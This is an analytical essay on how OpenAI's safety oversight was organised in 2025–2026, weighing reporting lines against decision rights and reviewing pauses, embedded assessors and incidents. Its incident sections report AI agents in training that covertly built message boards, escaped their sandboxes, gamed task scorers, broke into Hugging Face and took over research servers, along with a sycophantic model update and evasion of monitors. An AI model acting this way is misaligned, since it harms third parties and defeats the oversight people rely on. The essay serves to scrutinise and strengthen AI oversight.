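A bank regulator would probably start with the unknowns, because they determine whether a head of safety can risk annoying an executive. There are a few clues. The Preparedness team had some access to the board through a monthly report, which OpenAI dropped in April 2025, but the rules did not promise anyone a private meeting. Chen announced the July 2026 changes in a memo to staff, and Zeff's account of it does not mention board approval, which is weak evidence that Chen did not need it.

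The table also depends on who counts as the head of safety after July. Jain's job is more suitable because it has no known responsibility for building models, but she is probably three levels below Altman, and the Basel Committee expects a chief risk officer to have stature in the company. Glaese is more senior, but she also runs alignment research and, by some accounts, teams that supply training data. Heidecke had both seniority and separation from model building until March, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have had both since July.

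Critics of the March memo are therefore right that it removed something a bank regulator would value. But nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Heidecke met the other two conditions when he reported to Altman, so it would be a mistake to treat that period as a model of independence.

### Three replies

AI has few standards as settled as the published ones an inspector at a nuclear plant uses to check a weld. According to 爱范儿, Robinson made a similar point, writing that researchers do not have a complete definition of alignment and that a model may be clever enough to recognise a test and disguise its behaviour. A defender of the merger could argue that, without such standards, an independent head of safety would have only an informed opinion, and that the people with the best-informed opinions work in research.

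This is a good reason to hire researchers as safety staff, but it does not show that they should report to the head of research. The lack of standards may even make the reporting line more important, because a tester who has only their judgement, and no measurement that could prove a hostile manager wrong, depends on that manager's willingness to listen. Some checks also need no new science. Before a model in training broke its limits, an internal auditor could have tested whether OpenAI's monitoring system would shut down a model that did so.

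A separate team is also easy to ignore. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in 2008, had a chief risk officer and formal limits on risk. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner in its bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that Lehman's managers had exceeded those limits, and raised some of them, as they bet more heavily on property. They had moved the chief risk officer to another job in 2007. The investigators of the Columbia accident dealt with this problem by giving their technical authority the sole right to grant waivers, which managers needed. Managers could easily ignore or reassign a head of safety who had a separate reporting line but no such power.

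The strongest objection is that Altman wants to launch models too. He was raising money and preparing new products throughout the time Heidecke reported to him. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, when Heidecke probably already reported directly to Altman. A chief executive has wider concerns than a head of research, because he also has to deal with lawsuits and regulators and protect the company's reputation. He would at least hear the case for a delay from someone who wasn't responsible for delivering a launch. But he can still reject that case and replace the person who made it.

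The Basel Committee's solution was to involve the board, so critics who only want to undo the March memo are probably asking for too little. A stricter version of their proposal would leave Glaese in charge of alignment research and building safeguards, but give the people who test models their own head. That person would report to Altman, who would need the board's approval to dismiss them. Testers could still work beside the training teams from the first week, so OpenAI would keep most of the benefit of finding flaws early, although it would probably lose some speed and some goodwill between the two groups.

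## The argument that decision rights matter more than reporting lines

The Columbia investigators wanted their technical authority to have the sole right to grant waivers, which is a different kind of protection from a separate reporting line. On a third view of OpenAI's safety work, independence depends much more on who may approve, refuse or inspect a model than on who manages the testers. On this view, a tester who reports to Chen, but whose findings must go to a committee that can stop a launch, would be better placed than one who reports to Altman and whose findings nobody has to read.

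Two American attorneys general seem to have thought decision rights mattered more than reporting lines when they negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring in 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists commitments that include a board committee with the power to halt releases, but none about who manages the safety staff. But the officials' job was to protect a nonprofit's control of a company, so they were bound to think mostly about boards.

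OpenAI's published rules also support this view, because they do not seem to give the head of Safety Systems the right to stop a launch. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the "safety organization leader" helps the Safety Advisory Group oversee the rules. Under the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, the head of Safety Systems may propose changes to the rules. Neither role includes a vote on a model. When Altman moved Heidecke under Chen in March 2026, Heidecke lost direct access to the chief executive but is not known to have lost any formal power.

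### The rules of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, was fairly mechanical. The Preparedness team scored each model's risk from low to critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked having separate limits for release and further training. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) was to review the team's reports and send them to the company's leaders and the board at the same time. The leaders would decide, and the board could reverse their decision.

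The 2025 version relies more on judgement. OpenAI may release a model with High capabilities once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it had stopped testing safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, because it now considered that approach flawed, and would examine each safeguard more thoroughly instead. This is probably better science, but people can disagree more easily about whether safeguards are sufficient than about a test score, so it matters more who decides.

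SAG reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership" then makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. It can also decide without SAG, which, according to the framework, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The board would have received SAG's reports automatically under the 2023 rules, but its committee may now have to know what to ask for.

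OpenAI defines its leadership, for this purpose, as "the CEO or a person designated by them". The rules would therefore let Altman hand these decisions to Chen, who would then decide whether his own division's models were safe enough to release. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether Altman has designated anyone. He gave up direct oversight of safety in March 2026, so it would not be very surprising if he had. For anyone who thinks decision rights matter most, whether he has done so matters more than whether Jain is two or three steps below him.

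The rules also allow OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

Models at the Critical level are a harder test of the rules. In 2025, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. It then rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 without having published an update. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, argued that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards. OpenAI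 did set out stronger safeguards for Astra when it announced the rating. It was preparing a new version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, but does not seem to have published it by early December.

### Who appoints the Safety Advisory Group

Altman or his designee appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve one year and can be reappointed. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. OpenAI does not seem to have named a new chair since Agarwal left in July 2026.

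The members' names do not seem to be public either. OpenAI describes SAG as a "cross-functional" group of its leaders, so some members probably work outside research, but it is unclear how many report to Chen. Any member, even one from the legal department, needs the approval of Altman or his designee to stay on after a year. This gives members a reason to be careful about which launches they oppose. The rules also gently discourage opposition, since SAG is supposed to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

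SAG has more control over the evidence than over the decision. It approves the threat models that OpenAI tests against and decides whether a doubtful case falls under the rules. Before making a recommendation, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red teaming, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. It can also seek an independent opinion on the evidence. A determined chair could use these powers to delay a launch for some time, although Altman could still go ahead without waiting.

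### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its four members were Altman, board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Altman therefore helped oversee decisions that the company's own rules assigned to him.

Altman left the committee that September, when it became independent under Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could now delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

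The restructuring of October 2025 made this power more secure. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The SSC stayed with the nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the SSC can require extra safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

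Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, partly because the nonprofit could halt a model's release. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

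It is less clear whether the committee can find out what it needs to know. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The coalition also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how it interprets "safety and security", an interpretation that determines which decisions the committee may review. The term clearly covers a release, but it may not cover a decision to restart a test after an agent has crashed a server.

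The full board can also reverse decisions, but it is not very separate from the company. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, all except Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the company's board, according to the watchdog site *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman is one of the nine, though no other director works in the company's management.

### New rules in 2026

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI can face penalties under California law if it violates the Frontier Governance Framework.

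But it contains little about who decides. OpenAI must document why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, taking account of SAG's recommendations, but it does not specify who makes that judgement and refers readers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework for more detail. OpenAI (2026) described that framework as still "the foundation" of its approach when it published the new document. The most important roles are therefore set out in a document that the company wrote for itself, rather than in the rules that carry legal penalties.

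The Frontier Governance Framework adds one overseer of these risks for European purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. That board and the SSC both see important changes to the framework.

Not For Private Gain calls this framework weaker partly because OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside advice. That slightly overstates a real difference, because the Preparedness Framework promises outside testing only when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible.

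In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring the company to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

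When thousands of agents practise hacking in a training run, a safety case shifts the burden of proof from a worried tester, who would otherwise have to persuade someone that an agent might escape, to the people who want to continue, who have to show that it probably won't. They might present the results of recent attacks on the sandbox, evidence that monitors cover every agent, and a record of how staff handled earlier incidents. If the monitors cover only 80% of the agents, a tester can point to that gap without having to prove that an escape is likely.

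This could fill a large gap, because the 2025 rules require security controls while OpenAI develops a High model but require most of the safeguards only when it deploys the model. The attack on Hugging Face began in tests before any release. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It is not known whether the SSC heard about either decision.

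In November OpenAI also described reviews at two later points, before staff start using a model and before its public release. Some of the protection in the research stage is now automatic. Training runs have no internet connection, and a job stops if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop is also a kind of decision right, because whoever wrote the rule decided in advance that the job must stop, and no manager has to agree at the time.

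### One model at every gate

Suppose OpenAI is training a model that turns out to be very good at hacking, and the researchers want to continue the reinforcement learning run. They document how they have isolated the model and how they will monitor it, and someone has to accept the document. It is unclear who, but as a general rule Altman or his designee makes the final decisions.

Next, testers have the model attack ten practice networks. OpenAI has decided in advance that breaking into five would suggest High capability, and the model breaks into six. The testers put this result in a Capabilities Report, and SAG concludes that the model has reached High.

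OpenAI's staff then want to use the model widely in their own work. Hacking is the only category in which a High rating sets a specific condition for this. OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. If a Safeguards Report showed that an automated monitor caught 98 of 100 staged attempts to misbehave, SAG would have to judge whether two misses were too many.

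Before release, a further report covers misuse by customers. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. If it recommends another month's work, Altman or his designee can agree or decide to launch anyway. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can then stop the launch.

| Gate | Who supplies the evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who sits in research |
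|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the training run | Probably the training team and Safety Systems | Unclear | Probably Altman or his designee | The board; the SSC can require safeguards | Both suppliers of evidence |
| Rating the model High | Probably Safety Systems | SAG | SAG makes the finding; Altman or his designee has the final say | The board | Safety Systems |
| Wide use by staff | Probably Safety Systems, alignment researchers and the security team | SAG | Altman or his designee | The board; the SSC can require safeguards | Everyone supplying evidence except the security team |
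| Release | Probably Safety Systems and the security team | SAG | Altman or his designee | The SSC can halt it; the board can reverse the decision | Safety Systems |

Research staff supply most of the evidence at every gate, and some SAG members may also work in research. But unless Altman's designee is Chen, the final decision and the power to overrule it lie outside the research division, which is roughly what supporters of decision rights want. If the designee is Chen, the person who decides also works in research, so Altman's choice could undo much of the separation without any change to the organisation chart.

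### Four embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access inside OpenAI to check its models and safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. OpenAI gives the same reason for putting its safety staff close to training, but embedded assessors don't work for OpenAI.

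On 12 September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. Ten days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported the company's principles for such work, which included time for OpenAI to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

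- Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are checking whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during staff use, and whether the model's written reasoning would give it away.
- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is only a preliminary agreement.
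- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a six-week project on site. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff are to review how well the company's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly).
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of them.

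Assessors have considerable access. Depending on the project, they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this is not what Altman promised. Assessors get the access their agreed project needs, whereas an employee can also ask about neighbouring projects. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than promised.

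Apollo, which plans two reports, has disclosed the most about its right to publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

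Conversations with employees come under a stricter rule. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but probably not that the monitor had been off. But the rule does protect OpenAI from gossip presented as a finding, and it gives Apollo a good reason to ask for the records.

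OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. It is unclear who makes the final decision if an assessor and the company disagree about access or a redaction. Apollo's most useful remedy is probably its right to tell the public what it could not examine.

The four organisations differ in how independent they are likely to be. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire may still make the models safer, but it is closer to an outside specialist than an auditor. METR and Apollo have more freedom to reach conclusions OpenAI would dislike.

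None of the four seems to have the right to refuse anything. They can inspect and, within limits, publish, but a launch or training run can go ahead even if they disagree. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### Who gathers the evidence

The main objection to relying on decision rights is that a committee can refuse only what somebody brings to it. In the hacking example, the model broke into six practice networks. Suppose instead that the testers had asked for another week and more chips to build better attack tools, and their managers in research had said no. With ordinary tools, the model breaks into three networks, below the mark of five. SAG sees the lower result and recommends no further action. The model doesn't get a High rating, so nobody has to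 write the Safeguards Reports that the rating would have required. Everyone keeps their formal rights, but Altman and the SSC receive no warning.

OpenAI's rules are meant to prevent this. Testers are supposed to use the most capable settings and the best tools available, and to treat any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. But someone still has to decide when the testers have tried hard enough, and that person gets chips and staff through the research division.

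Adding more committees does not help much, because they read the same test reports and collect no new evidence. Suppose ten models each have a serious flaw, and OpenAI's testers miss three of the flaws. If SAG, Altman and the SSC all rely on the testers' reports, they will approve those three models, however willing they are to block a release. Now suppose an outside team collects new evidence by running its own tests, and catches half of what the first team missed. On average, only 1.5 flawed models would then get through.

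Supporters of decision rights can reply that several groups are already able to check the reports. SAG can order a deep dive, the SSC can demand information, and METR can search OpenAI's largest training run for failures that the company's tests missed. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, so they may notice a suspiciously gentle assessment. Staff inside research can evidently report bad news too, since Jain explained in September that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for release (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

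This reply is convincing about the release decision but weaker about earlier ones. By the time of a release, a model has been through many tests, and the SSC has a clear power to stop it. Early in training, fewer people are looking and nobody has published a clear list of who may say no, so the reporting line matters more. SAG's right to order deeper tests helps only if a member suspects that the first ones were too easy, and Altman or his designee controls the resources to carry out the framework.

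Giving the SSC a few technical staff of its own would strengthen it without changing anyone's reporting line. These staff could have the right to see results before managers edit them and to order tests that research has declined to run. The 2025 agreements already require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. The group could be small, since it would only have to repeat tests that someone had an incentive to skip.

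## Whether safety concerns stopped or delayed models

The three views imply different outcomes when someone at OpenAI worries about a model. If integration works, safety staff should find flaws during training and get them fixed with little fuss. If a separate reporting line matters, warnings should have had more effect before March 2026 than after. If decision rights matter most, the effect of warnings should differ little between the two periods and depend on whether anyone had the power or the duty to stop the model.

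OpenAI has described several cases in some detail, but it almost never names the person who made the decision. The last column of the table shows who the head of Safety Systems reported to at the time.

| Case | Source of the concern | Who decided | Outcome | Safety head's superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | Not named | Launched, then withdrawn within days | Probably Altman |
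| Shortened testing, reported April 2025 | People familiar with the tests | Not named | No known delay | Probably Altman |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | OpenAI's own findings | Not named | Launched, with the problem disclosed | Chen or Glaese |
| Hugging Face incident, May to July 2026 | A team that saw warning signs in May | Leaders of the July response, not named | Tests resumed, and the attack followed | Chen, then Glaese |
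| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Early evidence of its hacking ability | Not named | Release slowed, then launched by 11 September | Glaese |
| Pause announced on 18 August 2026 | The attack and the evidence about Astra | Not named | Some training stopped for two weeks | Glaese |
| Pause of 20 September to 1 October 2026 | A model's unauthorised internet access | Not named | Training of the most capable models stopped | Glaese |
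| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety tests | Not named; Jain explained it | Held back | Glaese |

### The GPT-4o update

Most of what is known about the sycophantic update comes from OpenAI's own review. Before the launch, the automated tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But some of the experts who talk to each new model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

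The update had good test results, but a few people had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI decided to launch it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's written instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

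Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts. That is mostly fair, but the experts' warning was vaguer than it looks in hindsight. Some of them were more worried about the change in tone and style, and nobody had explicitly listed sycophancy as something to look for. Whoever made the decision may never have heard that the update could encourage a user's delusions or rash plans.

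The experts were also probably not Heidecke's staff, since OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers, which sounds more like the Model Behavior team than Safety Systems. There is no evidence that Heidecke took an objection to Altman and lost, or that either of them knew of one, so the case doesn't show that direct access to the chief executive is ineffective. But it does show that OpenAI could launch a model against its testers' instincts even before it moved safety into research almost a year later.

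Supporters of integration can also point out that OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's habit of reflecting the user's own views and mood), but had not made their work part of the launch checks. Supporters of decision rights have stronger evidence. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI was extending its tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block launches, so a tester who noticed that a model was sycophantic had no test on which to fail it.

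OpenAI promised to start formally treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good.

### Less time for tests

The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, where they had once had months. Heidecke told the paper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He probably reported to Altman at the time, so testing times began to shrink while safety was outside the research organization, as it was when the GPT-4o mistake happened.

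An anonymous employee had earlier made a similar complaint to The Washington Post, saying that OpenAI planned a launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe, according to a July 2024 article republished by TechYes. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said. OpenAI's safety staff have worked under at least three arrangements since then, and people have complained about haste under all of them.

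Shorter testing matters most for flaws that testers find by chance. If a tester has a 5% chance each day of noticing a particular flaw, the chance of finding it is about 95% in 60 days (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) but about 23% in five days (1 − 0.95⁵). Automated tests can offset much of this loss for flaws that someone has already thought of, but they do little to catch a flaw like sycophancy in 2025, for which OpenAI had no launch test.

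Shortened testing is another reason not to judge a safety team by how many releases it delays. A team given five days to test a model may raise fewer objections than a team given sixty.

### GPT-5.6

The launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 tested the promise OpenAI had made after the GPT-4o affair. According to Zeff, OpenAI considered GPT-5.6 its most capable model so far for autonomous coding tasks, despite the misaligned behaviour the company had acknowledged. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI knew about the problem by the launch, told the public, and released the model anyway.

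That decision could be reasonable. OpenAI may have formally considered the behaviour, found it mild, and trusted its monitoring to catch the rest. Critics of the merger would say such decisions are to be expected when the executive who delivers the models also manages the people who judge them. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing whether Safety Systems objected.

The timing doesn't help much either, because it is unclear whether the launch came before or after Chen's memo that week. Whoever approved the launch probably relied on assessments made while Heidecke still ran Safety Systems under Chen.

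### Warnings in May, an attack in July

The Hugging Face incident is the most serious and best-documented case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when the company was training several research models it did not plan to release. The AI agents in these runs were supposed to work separately and mostly without internet access, but some found ways to leave messages for one another, and some got onto the internet.

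An OpenAI team noticed both things in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and the next day the company opened a security incident. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests of the models' hacking ability resumed. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not know about the agents' message board. On 8 July the agents set up another one. Over the following days, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

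Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act is more relevant here. About six weeks passed between the team's discovery and the July response, and in that time the information did not reach the people who most needed it.

OpenAI has not identified the team that saw the signs in May. If it was a research or safety team, it had been under Chen since March, while security was under Brockman, and the two reporting lines met only at Altman. In that case, moving safety into research would have brought safety staff closer to the training runs but no closer to the people who handle break-ins. Safety and security were already separate departments before the March memo, so the memo did not create this gap. But the gap is evidence against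 the claim that the merger solved OpenAI's coordination problems.

Security's position deserves more attention than critics of the merger give it. As Zeff reported, Brockman was also leading the product teams, and in July he took on the strategy for selling the products. If security still reported to him, he was responsible both for containing the models and for getting them to customers, which is much the same conflict of interest that people see in Chen's job.

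The incident also supports one premise of the case for integration. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the records, they found that two behaviours had become more common among the agents during a training run that contributed to the main model: cheating by probing the systems around them, and communicating without permission. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. Monitors that covered the whole run might have caught this in May or June, when OpenAI could have corrected it by changing a training run, before it had to apologise to another company.

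The tests also had a flaw that somebody could have found earlier. Of the 898 tasks in the set, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Many of the agents seem to have been stuck on tasks with no solution and kept looking for a way to cheat. Removing those tasks, or rewarding an agent for reporting that it could not solve a task, would have removed much of the incentive to cheat.

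Safety had been part of research for only about two months when the signs appeared. Still, integration was supposed to help in just this situation, with flaws visible in training and safety staff under the same chief as the trainers. Either the safety staff didn't see the flaws, or they saw them and little happened as a result.

### What METR was able to examine

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the incident. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, so that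 they could fool the scorer.

METR accepted no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It found OpenAI forthcoming. The company twice invited the investigators back, which it did not have to do, and the second time was to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps.

The investigation was also narrow, covering only 26 June to 13 July, dates set by OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, although they considered the agents often unreliable. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some judgement calls in the drafting.

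Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control* objects most that METR's investigation left out what happened next, when agents took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research servers, which it calls the most concerning event of all. METR confirms that this event was outside its scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and plans to fix the problems. METR studied what the agents did and why, but not which employees knew about it, whom they told, or who let the tests resume. That omission matters at least as much for the question of independence, because it leaves the best outside evidence about the incident with almost no information about reporting lines.

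### The pause announced in August

OpenAI stopped some work as soon as it understood what had happened. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity" and said staff were regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee about them. The committee was evidently informed after the attack.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its internal red lines*, Nolan (2026) reports that some outside experts thought the models may have reached the category in which OpenAI's own rules require it to halt development temporarily. Their view was plausible, because the agents had found and used unknown security flaws on their own, which is roughly what the Critical level for hacking describes. But the duty to halt depends on OpenAI's own rating of its models. OpenAI first gave the Critical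 rating in September, to Astra, so it had evidently not given it to the research model that led the attack. By then, staff had taken the research model out of use, which made rating it less urgent.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing the attack and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to check the safeguards. Much other work had also stopped until teams could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

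OpenAI gave something up by pausing, and it also committed a lot of computing power to monitoring its models. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it checks, or about twenty extra chips for every hundred running a model with tools. Research leaders found these chips within weeks, though only after an attack that made headlines around the world, whereas a safety team outside research might have had to lobby for them for months.

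Under the new monitoring, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that Pachocki knew the written reasoning that some of this monitoring relies on can mislead, and said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce that risk.

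If everything works, a dangerous run should stop about an hour after detection. Like a safety case, the rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. In July, eleven days passed between the agents' second message board and the first effective alarm.

The pause did not stop OpenAI's progress. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping and that companies now preferred the milder word "pacing". Altman had told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

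The caution over Astra lasted about five weeks, a real delay for a company that releases models so often. On 7 August OpenAI decided that the model might have reached the Critical level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company was slowing the release. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, with stronger safeguards, and had launched the model by 11 September. But its own safety staff were not the only people asking for care. OpenAI was also under pressure from the attack, and companies had just learned of a government framework for reviewing powerful models.

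### The pause of September

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models on 20 September. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In this episode, which Robinson described in his resignation essay, the monitoring alerted staff but the automatic shutdown failed.

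OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape of 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. Some press accounts make the cause look different. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, notes that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that, in separate incidents over the summer, its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. But OpenAI later said the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, so it had apparently begun before the disclosure about the websites.

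This pause is slightly better evidence of a working safety process than the one in August. As far as is known, the model had not attacked anyone, yet OpenAI stopped a whole class of training over a limited breach. In July, by contrast, it had patched a crashed service and carried on. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Reuters reported on 23 October that training had restarted with internet access blocked.

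The failure of the automatic shutdown is a problem for people who trust decision rights, because the right to stop a model is useful only if the shutdown mechanism works. Someone has to test that mechanism while the model is still behaving well.

It is unclear who ordered either pause. It could have been Altman, since *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he had discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival companies, at a staff meeting earlier in September. It could also have been Chen or Pachocki. If research leaders chose to pause without being pushed, that would be good evidence for integration. It would be evidence against integration if Altman or the board had to insist.

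### Pressure to ship

In August 2026 OpenAI staff told Wired about pressure to release products, and Barak called for the company to change its culture. People who complain to a journalist after a disaster are not a random sample of the staff, but Barak's criticism is harder to dismiss because he was not leaving the company.

Brockman may well mean it when he calls safety a requirement, but he also sees it as close to a bottleneck, and a company in a race usually tries to get through bottlenecks faster. Even when testing is required, a tester can feel that everyone is waiting for her to finish.

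OpenAI had strong reasons to hurry. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), citing TIME, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue that summer at more than $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. Altman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind in part of its research. While the largest training run was still on hold, he also said that getting AI safety right was "more important than any company's momentum".

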